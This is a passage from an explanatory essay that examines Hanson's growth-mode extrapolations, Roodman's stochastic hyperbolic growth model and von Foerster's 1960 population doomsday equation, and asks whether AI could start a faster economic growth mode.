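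Hanson also looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before the whole economy did. Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all slow once the size of the economy limits them. A new mode would be a rare exception that changes the economy enough to raise total growth to its own rate. His best candidate is science. Using figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, he notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. The new mode might therefore be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas the old one relied on seeds and artefacts passing from place to place.

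Hanson says the coincidence supports this only weakly, and the range of possible measures weakens that support further. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers doubled every 10. He notes that broader measures tend to grow faster, so one can probably find a measure of science that matches a doubling time of either 15 years or 6.3 years.

### How well the curves fit

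The average error is 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES model. The best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an average error of 10%. Hanson prefers the CES model, though its total squared error is only 8.5% lower than that of the sum of exponentials.

These errors measure how far the curves are from the estimates, which is much less than the estimates' likely distance from the truth. A curve that passes within 2% of such rough figures has mostly matched the judgement of the people who compiled them. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". He suggests a way to test the model against better evidence. If he is right, foragers' productive capacity should have grown fairly smoothly, even if rare disasters sometimes kept them from using it.

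Hanson ran a more demanding test by fitting both models only to the data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century:

| | Growth in output, 1900–2000 | Average doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | 35-fold | 19.5 |
| CES model | 22-fold | 22.4 |
| DeLong's estimates | 37-fold | 19.2 |

The first result is impressive because industry doesn't become the largest term in the full fit until 1903. However, the forecast relied on some knowledge of the twentieth century, since Hanson chose the number of terms after seeing that three terms fitted the whole series badly.

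The CES model did worse mainly because it put the industrial crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years with the shorter series to 6.3 with the full one. Hanson concludes that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates. This is reasonable, but both fits extrapolate the same kind of curve to a growth rate that the economy hasn't reached. If the curve has the wrong shape, both estimates will be wrong in the same way.

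### Parameters and errors

Each of Hanson's models has eight free parameters. The sum has a size and a growth rate for each of its four terms. The CES model has a size and a growth rate for each of its three terms, plus two exponents. A hyperbola has only two or three parameters, which explains part of its larger error. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum post by Ben Garfinkel, Roodman points out that a model with as many parameters as data points can match any series perfectly. The goal is to fit the data well with few parameters, which requires an agreed way to measure the fit.

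The 54 errors are not independent. Hanson observes that the main errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out. If output is below the curve at one date, it will probably be below it at the next, so the 54 points contain much less information than 54 independent observations. This weakens the case for the five or six extra parameters, although the usual statistical penalty for them would not come close to cancelling the gap between 10% and 1.7% if the errors were independent. It would help to know how often a smoothly accelerating economy with random setbacks produces a history that eight parameters can fit this well, but Hanson's paper doesn't include this comparison.

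This is why Roodman objects to fitting curves by least squares without an explicit model of the errors. In his own model, random shocks occur continuously and have lasting effects. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would affect all later output. Researchers can use such a model to estimate how likely a given history is and how uncertain each parameter is. Hanson's tables list the industrial doubling time as 6.3 years without a margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether 5 or 10 years would fit nearly as well.

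In Hanson's defence, this was normal in the field. Roodman found proper statistical methods in only one earlier paper, Kremer's from 1993. The test on data up to 1900 also gives some protection against overfitting, because useless extra parameters tend to produce bad predictions. But one test can't replace a margin of error, particularly when Hanson's preferred model did worse on it.

### Why a new mode would appear

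Roodman also objects to the economics of a sum of exponentials, in which every term is present from the beginning. Taken literally, the model implies that the processes that led to farming and industry were already at work in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and needed different amounts of time to grow large enough to notice. In the four-term model, the industrial term halves about 127 times going back from 1903 to the year 1, which leaves less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar a year, too little to correspond to any actual activity. Roodman notes that one can derive a sum of exponentials from a system of equations in which several quantities grow in fixed proportion to one another's sizes, but Hanson doesn't use this justification.

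Hanson suggests that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why people didn't adopt the faster way of growing earlier. In a variant of the idea, luck also matters. People in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode, so the discovery tends to come around a certain scale, but not exactly at it.

The suggestion removes the absurdity of the tiny industrial economy in the year 1. Even in the CES model, industry adds only about 5% to output in 1500, so assuming that it didn't exist before then would hardly change the curve or its fit. For the same reason, the good fit is no evidence for a threshold.

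Some support might come from the amount of growth within each mode. In the CES model, hunting multiplied output about 480-fold and farming about 190-fold, which are fairly similar for eras of such different lengths. The hunting figure depends on the estimate of 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, and doubling that estimate would halve the figure. The minimum-scale explanation also doesn't specify whether the threshold is one of size, density or technology. All three rose together over the long run, and two transitions are too few to separate them. Cold Takes sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a particular pattern in timing or speed, although it considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

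## Extrapolating to the next growth mode

Hanson's forecast that the world economy might one day double every two weeks comes from repeating the past speed-ups once more. The argument has four premises:

1. World output has grown in a few long modes, each with its own steady rate.
2. Each mode grew roughly 100 to 250 times as fast as the one before it.
3. The economy is capable of a still faster mode.
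4. The next transition will resemble the earlier ones, both in how much growth speeds up and in how much output grows beforehand.

If all four are true, a mode with a doubling time of weeks should appear within about a century. Hanson gets the first two from his fitted curves. He assumes the other two but allows that the economy may instead be close to fundamental limits that rule out anything faster. He makes the idea of resemblance precise by treating the speed-up at each transition as a random draw from a fixed distribution, so the past speed-ups are sample values for the next one.

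### From six years to two weeks

Hanson's preferred model, the CES combination of three exponentials, has a fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by each past speed-up gives the forecast:

| Earlier transition | Doubling times (years) | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 34 million to 224,000 | 152 times | 2.2 weeks |
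| Hunting to farming | 224,000 to 909 | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 to 6.3 | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson gives 2.1 weeks for the first row, presumably because he didn't round the inputs. He calls the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

His other model, the sum of four exponentials, fits the same data about equally well but gives a much less precise forecast. In it, industry doubles every 15 years, and the unnamed mode with a 58-year doubling time splits the move from farming to industry into two smaller steps. The four speed-ups are by factors of about 150, 270, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be 0.1, 0.05, 1 or 4 years. The longest of these estimates is more than 70 times the shortest. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, below the 30% that usually counts as explosive. If the two small steps are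 merged into one, the speed-up from farming to industry is 57-fold, and the next doubling time is about three months.

The starting point matters just as much, because the current doubling time, D, can enter the calculation twice. If the next jump is as large as the one from farming to industry, growth speeds up by a factor of 909/D, and the next doubling time is D divided by that factor, or D²/909. Doubling the estimate of D therefore quadruples the forecast doubling time.

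| Current doubling time | Next, after a jump like the one to farming | Next, after a jump like the one to industry |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES fit) | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (late twentieth century) | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 19 years (2000 to 2019) | 4 weeks | 5 months |
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | 5 weeks | 7 months |

Dividing 23 years by Hanson's fitted speed-ups of 144 to 246 gives a doubling time of one to two months. But this calculation uses two different doubling times for industry, 23 years as the starting point and 6.3 years to calculate the speed-up of 144. Using 23 years in both places gives the seven months in the table. Forecasting a doubling time of weeks therefore requires either an industrial doubling time that the world economy has never reached, or a speed-up as large as the one in the transition to farming, whose size depends on the least reliable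 population estimates in the series.

The forecast also changed as Hanson revised his work. In June 1998, he forecast a doubling time of one month to four years, arriving within about 50 years. In March 2000, he announced a revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) and wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. By May, the doubling time in the abstract was weeks rather than years. The sum of exponentials still gave nearly the same range as in 1998, so the forecast doubling time became shorter and its range narrower mainly because he now preferred the other curve.

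Freethink's 2025 essay *AI can dramatically expand human agency* looks at the same three eras but predicts much slower growth than Hanson does. It notes that yearly growth was below a hundredth of a percent in the stone age, a fraction of a percent under farming, and in single digits under industry. It concludes that a fourth age would have double-digit growth, with the economy doubling in a matter of years, which is dozens of times longer than Hanson's doubling time. This is a natural way to read the pattern, but it is a looser calculation than Hanson's because it extends rough ranges of growth rates instead of multiplying by a measured ratio.

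### When the transition would come

Hanson applies the same reasoning to the amount of growth within each mode to estimate the date of the next transition. If every mode multiplies output by a similar factor before the next one takes over, one can calculate when industry will have grown by as large a factor as an earlier mode did. For the CES model, he also tries counting how many times each term doubles while it is the largest.

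| Model and assumption | If industry lasts like farming | Like hunting | Like brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, similar growth in output | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, similar growth in output | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, similar doublings of the leading term | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The sum of exponentials also gives 1963, if industry lasts only as long as the unnamed mode before it. Three of the ten dates had therefore passed when Hanson published them. The other two come from the CES model, in which industry had added more doublings by 2000 than farming or hunting did. The 1963 date puts the next mode decades before industry becomes the largest term in the sum, in 2020. Hanson notes this oddity but does not resolve it.

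The dates in the last row can be recomputed from farming's term, which doubled about 7.6 times between 4856 BCE and 2020. Another 7.6 doublings at 6.3 years each would take 48 years, until 2067 or 2068. At 23 years each, they would take until the 2190s.

Hanson's popular accounts depend on the same assumption about faster industrial growth. One version, reposted as *Next really big enormous thing* (2006), predicts a new mode within about seven more doublings of the industrial economy, or within "the next seventy years". That allows ten years per doubling, but the essay has just given the doubling time as fifteen years, which would make seven doublings take 105 years.

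*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) uses a different theory, which models growth as a market for investment. People's impatience to consume limits investment in the familiar slow mode, while only the world's total wealth limits it in the fast mode. Historical trends in this model put the switch to the fast mode roughly 150 years away, compared with about 50 years in the growth-mode announcement of the same month.

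After his test on data up to 1900, Hanson trusted the predicted dates less than the predicted speeds. Applying the method to an earlier transition gives a much larger error than the forty years in that test. Someone in 1600 who knew Hanson's estimates of the dates and growth rates of hunting and farming, and assumed that farming would last as many doublings as hunting (8.9), would have predicted the next mode around the year 3200. This error is little more than one doubling, but it is large in years because the economy took 909 years to double under farming.

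### From growth rates to machine intelligence

Hanson's data consist of dates, populations and incomes. They include no measure of intelligence and don't show what would cause a new growth mode. Linking the next mode to AI requires a separate argument, which Hanson gives in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay.

He argues that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up such a small percentage of a rich economy that even a spectacular improvement in one of them would do little for the total. Radical nanotechnology would mostly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which was less than 10% of American output. Wages, however, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and labour contributes indirectly to much of the rest, so machines that could do most mental work would affect nearly everything. This is a good reason to consider AI the leading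 candidate if a transition is coming, but it doesn't make a transition more likely to match the earlier ones in size.

According to the essay, if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to its own growth rate, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal, and might grow a million-fold within two more. In the 2000 paper, Hanson illustrates the CES forecast with a mode that first affects growth noticeably in 2041. By 2047 in this example, output has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

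The published essay opens with Hanson saying that he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Hanson called this a bit too bold and printed the sentence from his last draft, which said that such a break "may" follow and would be "just as dramatic".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) with the growth modes, and estimates that another comparable transition would make the world economy double about every two weeks. Katja Grace, who led an online *Superintelligence reading group* that year, noted that he finds it hard to imagine an economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than human ones. He is inferring machine intelligence from fast growth, which doesn't imply that machine intelligence would produce growth that fast. One participant in the group thought the book's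 case depended on economic growth much less than the group's summary implied.

In a later Overcoming Bias post, Hanson still expected a change "within a century or so" that would take less than five years and lead to an economy that doubles every month or faster. A commenter objected that this is hardly a prediction, since most readers would be dead before anyone could check it. The same commenter quoted another of Hanson's papers, which models machine intelligence directly and has world output growing by 45% a year, with a doubling time of 18 months, almost 40 times the two-week figure. Different settings could change the model's answer, but the gap suggests that the two-week figure comes from the historical ratios rather than the economics of AI.

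Some economists reject the forecast altogether. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, by Magnus Vinding, quotes Bryan Caplan on *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy run by software copies of human brains. Caplan called its growth forecast "the single craziest claim" in the book and considered the arguments for it astoundingly weak. Vinding considers such opinions a significant but not decisive reason for doubt, and adds that even Hanson doesn't expect the growth explosion within the next couple of decades.

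### A sample of two

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* says the key thing to guess is the size of the next jump. Hanson has two speed-ups in human history to guess from, or three if brain growth counts. Two speed-ups of similar size are very weak evidence about the size of the next one, even though their similarity can suggest a law.

The speed-ups from hunting to farming and from farming to industry can be treated as two independent draws from a lognormal distribution. The standard formula for predicting another draw then gives a 95% range of about 50 minutes to 12 years for the next doubling time. This range includes a slowdown, since the calculation starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years. Adding the transition from brain growth to hunting narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks, so much of the apparent precision depends on that third case. Both ranges treat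 Hanson's fitted doubling times as exact.

The era of brain growth is weak evidence, since Hanson concedes that brain growth isn't directly comparable with growth in output. The hunting economy required human-sized brains, but it also required many other things, such as hands. IEEE Spectrum goes back further and suggests an era defined by the growth of the universe, but describes both early eras as very speculative.

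The projected dates for the next growth mode depend on the brain era even more than the projected speeds do. The essay counts nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make a new transition overdue. The estimate moves to about 2075 only when the essay includes sixteen doublings in the absolute size of the largest brains. Brain size relative to body size doubled only eleven times in 550 million years, and on that measure the next mode would have been due after one more doubling, in the 2020s.

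The transitions also have no agreed cause that would justify treating them as draws from one distribution. Grace, in the *Superintelligence reading group*, knew of no good explanation for what made those two periods special. She pointed out that an explanation also has to account for the rest of history, when growth did not jump.

How much those quiet times count depends on whether one measures them in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in two million years is one per million years, which makes the chance of another in the next century about 1 in 10,000. But the CES model has about 26 doublings of output since two million BCE, or about 13 per transition. At 23 years per doubling, the next century will contain a little over four doublings, which makes the chance of a transition nearly 30%. Counting by doublings makes more sense if a new mode can begin only once the economy reaches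 a certain size, but the history of output isn't enough to confirm this.

### Which events count as similar

An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar past events, so its result depends on the reference class, the set of events the forecaster considers similar. *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay by Ege Erdil on the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that the past growth transitions are the only reference class available for changes this dramatic. That is a fair description of the sample, but those transitions are in the class because growth sped up enormously, so including AI assumes most of what the forecast is meant to establish.

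One could instead compare AI with other great inventions. The IEEE Spectrum article itself names fire, writing, computers and plastics as innovations that left the basic growth rate unchanged, and finds no sign that any particular technology affected world output between 1950 and 2003. On that record, an important new technology will almost certainly not start a new growth mode. AI may be different because it could replace labour in general, but this is an inside-view argument, based on the particulars of AI, and has to be judged as one.

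A reader of Hanson's blog suggested that human evolution might be the only real precedent, since it replaced the exchange of DNA with the exchange of thoughts in words, and AI might cause another leap of that kind. If so, the growth rates of farming and industry would have little bearing on the next leap.

The premise that growth comes in modes is also open to dispute. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel considers a one-off modern transition at least as consistent with the evidence as steady acceleration. If the industrial revolution is the only such transition the data can establish, there is no series of transitions to extrapolate. Roodman describes the conventional inside view, in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. Output would then take at least 28 years to double. Roodman wants to use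 forecasts from long-run history alongside this view rather than in place of it, because the conflict between them exposes assumptions on both sides.

One problem with continuing the series is that if two past jumps make a third likely, a fourth should follow it, and so on. Suppose that the next mode doubles output every two weeks and lasts eight doublings, or sixteen weeks, and that each later mode is 150 times as fast as the one before and also lasts eight doublings. The infinitely many later modes would together take about 18 hours. Roodman observes that such a sequence would be a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

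Hanson considers an infinite series of growth modes quite unreasonable and asks only whether there might be one more. Even a slow mode that doubled output every two years would complete twenty doublings in forty years, and he thinks growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. On his own account, then, the pattern must break soon. His forecast requires at least one more transition before that happens, but the two past transitions give no reason to expect the break after the next one rather than before it.

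### Forecasts that would have seemed absurd

Hanson expects readers to find a two-week doubling time too fantastic to take seriously. He replies that similar predictions before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic.

His own figures give this reply some support. The person in 1600 who knew only about hunting and farming would have divided 909 years by 246 and predicted that the next mode would double output every 3.7 years. This would have sounded absurd to anyone living in an economy that took centuries to double. Yet the world economy reached a doubling time of about 15 years, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of four, a much smaller error than that of a forecast that nothing would change. One success can't validate the method, particularly when the same person would have missed the date by more than a thousand years. But it does show that sounding absurd is poor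 evidence against a growth forecast.

Cold Takes uses the history for a similarly limited purpose, to show that growth has not been constant over thousands of years. This answers the objection, made by some people, that AI capable of transforming the economy would break a long pattern of constant growth, and that anyone predicting it this century therefore bears a very high burden of proof. The answer requires no extrapolation, so it holds whether the next doubling time would be two weeks or four years.

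Still, earlier surprises coming true doesn't make a new prediction likely. Many outlandish forecasts fail, including some based on the same kind of long-run data. Hanson mentions the first attempts to fit accelerating curves to world population, which predicted an infinite number of people early in the twenty-first century and became a standard warning against taking a model too literally.

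## Hyperbolic growth and the predicted dates of infinity

The failed population forecasts that Hanson mentions came from fitting the hyperbolic equation (growth rate = s times size to the power B) to past data. The fitted curve becomes infinite at a specific date. A famous 1960 paper gave 13 November 2026, which has now passed, and Roodman's estimates range from 2041 to 2073.

### From the equation to a date

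A change of variable makes it clear why the curve must reach infinity. Let y be output, and define x = y^(−B). As output grows, x shrinks, and it reaches zero only when output is infinite. If output grows at the rate s·y^B, then x changes at the rate

dx/dt = −B · y^(−B) · s · y^B = −sB

Output cancels out, so x loses the same amount every year however large the economy is. It falls in a straight line and reaches zero after x/(sB) years. Since the current growth rate g is s·y^B, this simplifies to:

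years until infinity = 1 / (B × g)

For example, an economy with a B of 0.55 that is currently growing at a continuous rate of 4% a year is about 45 years from infinity. If B is 0, x always equals 1 and growth is exponential.

Each doubling of output multiplies x by 2^(−B), so it takes a fixed share of the time left before the predicted date of infinity. That share is half when B is 1 and about 32% when B is 0.55.

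B also measures how much growth depends on contact between people. Roodman points out that two populations that each grow exponentially at 3% still grow at 3% when counted together, so exponential growth requires no interaction between them. Hyperbolic growth does require interaction, perhaps because ideas spread from one group to the other. With a B of 0.55, splitting the world into two isolated halves would cut the growth rate of each by about a third.

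### A worked example

With Roodman's preferred B of 0.55 and the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next doubling takes 0.68 times as long, or 13 years, and each later one takes 0.68 times as long as the one before:

| Doubling after 2019 | Length | Years since 2019 at its end | Output, relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13 years | 13.0 | 2 |
| 2nd | 8.9 years | 21.8 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6.1 years | 27.9 | 8 |
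| 4th | 4.1 years | 32.0 | 16 |
| 5th | 2.8 years | 34.9 | 32 |
| 6th | 1.9 years | 36.8 | 64 |
| 10th | 5 months | 40.0 | 1,024 |
| 14th | 33 days | 40.7 | 16,384 |
| 15th | 23 days | 40.8 | 32,768 |

All the remaining doublings occur within the following seven weeks, and the series ends around 2060. Growth becomes explosive (over 30% a year) in about 2053, when output is 25 times its 2019 level.

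On the hyperbolic path, output would rise some 16,000-fold before the first doubling that takes less than a month begins. People would first live through doublings of about nine, six, four and three years. In Hanson's forecast, by contrast, the doubling time drops from years to weeks within a single transition. The hyperbolic forecast is easier to test, because growth would already have to average 5.5% a year between 2019 and 2032.

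The predicted date of infinity depends heavily on the starting growth rate. Because growth speeds up within each doubling, the table implies that output was growing by about 4.5% a year in 2019. In Roodman's series, it grew by only 2.9% that year. Starting from 2.9% moves the predicted date to about 2083.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. As Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains, they thought a larger human population might grow faster because people cooperate, unlike fruit flies in a jar, whose numbers level off as the jar gets crowded. Their fit had a B of almost exactly 1, so population on the curve is roughly 180 billion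 divided by the number of years left until it reaches infinity.

IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives the fitted date as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That falls in mid-November 2026, when the 13th is both a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he used the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth. He wasn't predicting that the population would literally become infinite. The paper argued that birth rates would have to fall by about half.

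"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also calculated that Charlemagne could have used its equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This suggests that the pattern had held for a long time, but it couldn't show that it would hold for another 66 years.

The next table compares their curve with Roodman's population series up to 2019 and the United Nations estimate for 2024:

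| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the forecast looked too low, if anything. The bibliography on Stuart Umpleby's website lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to IBTimes UK, it fell behind around 1993. Small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement, since actual population crosses the forecast curve at about that time.

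The growth rate had peaked long before this, in 1968 according to Roodman's figures or in 1963, at 2.3%, according to IBTimes UK. The biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

Population was about 13% above the curve when it began growing more slowly than the curve in about 1974, so it did not fall below the curve until twenty years later. Comparing growth rates would therefore have revealed the break two decades earlier than comparing totals did.

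On the predicted day, the world population was about 8.3 billion. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) quotes the demographer Peter McDonald as saying that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. The 5.5-year margin did not account for changes in fertility. It measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation continued to hold.

Even on that assumption, the date is less certain than the margin suggests, because a close fit to past population doesn't determine it very well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve, notes that with a different exponent, an infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

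### Kremer's regression

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted population as a function of time, so they had to estimate the date of infinity along with the shape of the curve. In 1993, Kremer instead compared the growth rate in each interval of his million-year population series with the population at the start of that interval. This tests the scale effect without assuming an end date.

Roodman reports that Kremer, using data up to 1960, estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) With B at 1.22, doubling the population more than doubles its growth rate. World population grew by nearly 1.9% a year in the 1950s, and if growth had kept following this pattern, population would have become infinite shortly after 2000.

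Stopping in 1960 left out the fall in birth rates that ended the pattern. The cutoff had a theoretical reason, since Kremer's model mostly relied on income per person staying at a Malthusian level, which was no longer true. But that also means the estimate describes a mechanism that no longer operates in the same form.

Roodman admires Kremer's work but objects to how it treats chance. Kremer's regression adds a separate random error to each interval's growth. In reality, a shock early in an interval changes the size of the population and so affects its growth for the rest of the interval. Roodman simulated histories in which B was 0.55, then estimated B with both Kremer's method and his own. The estimates from Kremer's method averaged close to 0.55 but were almost three times as spread out as those from Roodman's.

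### Chance in Roodman's model

Roodman wrote his paper in June 2020, and it appeared as a preprint in May 2026 with data that still end in 2019. His model starts from the hyperbolic equation and adds a constant rate of depreciation and random shocks with lasting effects.

The model has four parameters: s, B, the depreciation rate and the size of the shocks. To estimate them, Roodman calculates, from the output at each date in his series, how likely every possible output is at the next date. He then finds the parameter values that make the whole observed history most probable. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

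These probabilities would normally be very hard to calculate, so Roodman again uses x = y^(−B), which hits zero when output becomes infinite. He chooses the form of the shocks so that x follows a random process that is well known in finance and whose probabilities can be written as formulas. This choice ties the size of the shocks to the growth and depreciation terms, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random history has been.

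He can use the fitted parameters to generate alternative histories that start from the output of 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty, one takes off by 3000 BCE, and some still have not by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories, so by this standard the model describes the past well.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

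That last number is not a realistic probability, because the equation is far more likely to be wrong, or to stop applying, as it did for population. Random shocks make the date uncertain, but if the equation holds, they do almost nothing to prevent the infinity.

### How firm the date is

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data:

| Data begin | Observations after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median date of infinity |
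|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last version because it avoids the weakest data and leaves out the time before language, when new techniques may have spread no faster than their inventors' descendants. He uses one observation per decade after 1950 because yearly figures include short-term swings around a trend, which could bias B downwards.

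That is a reasonable argument, but the choice moves the date from 2073 to 2047, and Roodman says the spacing of the observations shouldn't matter if the model is correct. He also checks whether actual outputs are spread evenly across their predicted ranges, and whether there are long runs of high or low values. The two fits to yearly data fail both checks. The preferred fit fails the check for runs. It passes the check for evenness, but perhaps only because it has 35 observations.

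The fits that start in 1 million BCE have another problem. When the first version in the table starts from that year's output, 98% of its simulated histories never take off. Either humanity was extremely lucky, and only a lucky species would have descendants to notice, or the model leaves out something important. Roodman thinks it surely does. One omission is the Malthusian mechanism, which would have kept early economies more stable.

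Errors in the ancient data have less effect. When Roodman tested HYDE's error ranges, B barely changed and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. He also tried DeLong's series, which ends in 2000, and cut off his own at the same year for comparison. DeLong's series gave a B of 0.52 and a median date of 2022, while Roodman's gave 0.60 and 2031.

The predicted infinity was 31 years away with data up to 2000 and 28 years away with data up to 2019, so it came only three years closer over those 19 years.

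The date also depends on what one measures. For population alone, B is 0.56, less than half of Kremer's figure, and the median date is 2175, probably because Roodman's data include the fall in fertility. For world output per person, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028. But the model fits output per person badly. Most of its simulations of that series that start in 10,000 BCE reach infinity by 6600 BCE.

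### Instability rather than infinity

Roodman reads the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could turn into either an explosion or a collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output, but if there is another explosion, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

This reading comes partly from a more detailed simulation, in which output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, and each of these grows through reinvestment. Roodman ran it twice, starting both economies with one unit of people but giving the first 0.03107 units of everything else and the second 0.03117. The first sank into a poverty trap, while the second stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800. He chose the starting values to produce that date.

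Standard growth models avoid such behaviour because economists assume that some inputs, usually labour and technology, grow at a constant rate regardless of output, so steady growth is an assumption of the model rather than a result. When Roodman lets every input depend on output, steady growth almost never occurs. This is a good argument against treating constant growth as the default, but it doesn't show that the real economy is close to either extreme.

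In another simulation, he adds natural resources that slowly renew and that production uses up. The explosion comes about a thousand years earlier, but it exhausts the resources and output falls to zero. So a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without ending in infinity. He chose the rate of depletion for illustration, and nobody in the simulation changes their behaviour as resources run out, so the collapse is not a forecast.

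### The slowdown since the 1960s

The recent past is where the hyperbolic curve fits worst. Applying Roodman's preferred s and B to the size of the economy in each decade, and leaving out the shocks, gives the growth rate that the curve implies:

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 3.2% |
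| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.8% |

Output grew at about twice the implied rate in the 1960s and about half the implied rate in the 2010s. Population followed a similar pattern after 1960. Output rose above the long-run curve and then grew too slowly to stay there, so its level in 2019 was still close to the curve even though it was growing much more slowly than the curve implied.

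The blogger Scott Alexander attributes the departure from hyperbolic growth to population. In the past, more output led to more people and therefore more inventors. Around 1960, population growth stopped accelerating, and extra output increasingly went into higher incomes and machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but can't invent anything. He allows that a growing share of people now do research, which partly makes up for this, but also that discoveries are getting harder to make. On his account, growth could start accelerating again if AI made it possible to turn money into researchers again.

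Roodman's figures support only part of this explanation. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s and 1.7% in the 1980s, while growth in income per person fell from 3.0% to 1.3%, so most of the initial slowdown came from income per person. A shortage of inventors can't easily explain that, because a fall in births in 1970 would not have reduced the number of researchers until the 1990s. By the 2010s, population growth had fallen to 1.2% and growth in income per person had recovered to 2.4%. Slower population growth then accounted for a little over half of the drop in total growth since the 1960s. Alexander's account is therefore better at explaining why growth has not returned to an accelerating path than why it slowed when it did.

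Some of the apparent break also depends on the graph's end date. Alexander plotted doubling times against the number of years before 2020, which stretches out the most recent decades. One reader redrew the plot with 2050 and 2100 as the end dates and found that a straight line passed close to the latest points. The table above compares growth with the size of the economy, so it needs no end date, and it still shows the slowdown.

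Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that the current one might be a century-long pause. The slowdown has continued since 2019. His long-run line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and rises by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, or 7.6% a year. Actual growth has been far slower. If growth stays at 3% a year and B is 0.55, the formula predicts an infinity 61 years away, and the predicted date moves back by a year every year.

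## Separate revolutions or one long acceleration

Everyone in this debate accepts that the world economy grows far faster now than it did ten thousand years ago. They disagree about whether growth sped up in separate jumps, as in Hanson's growth modes, or more or less continuously, as in Roodman's model.

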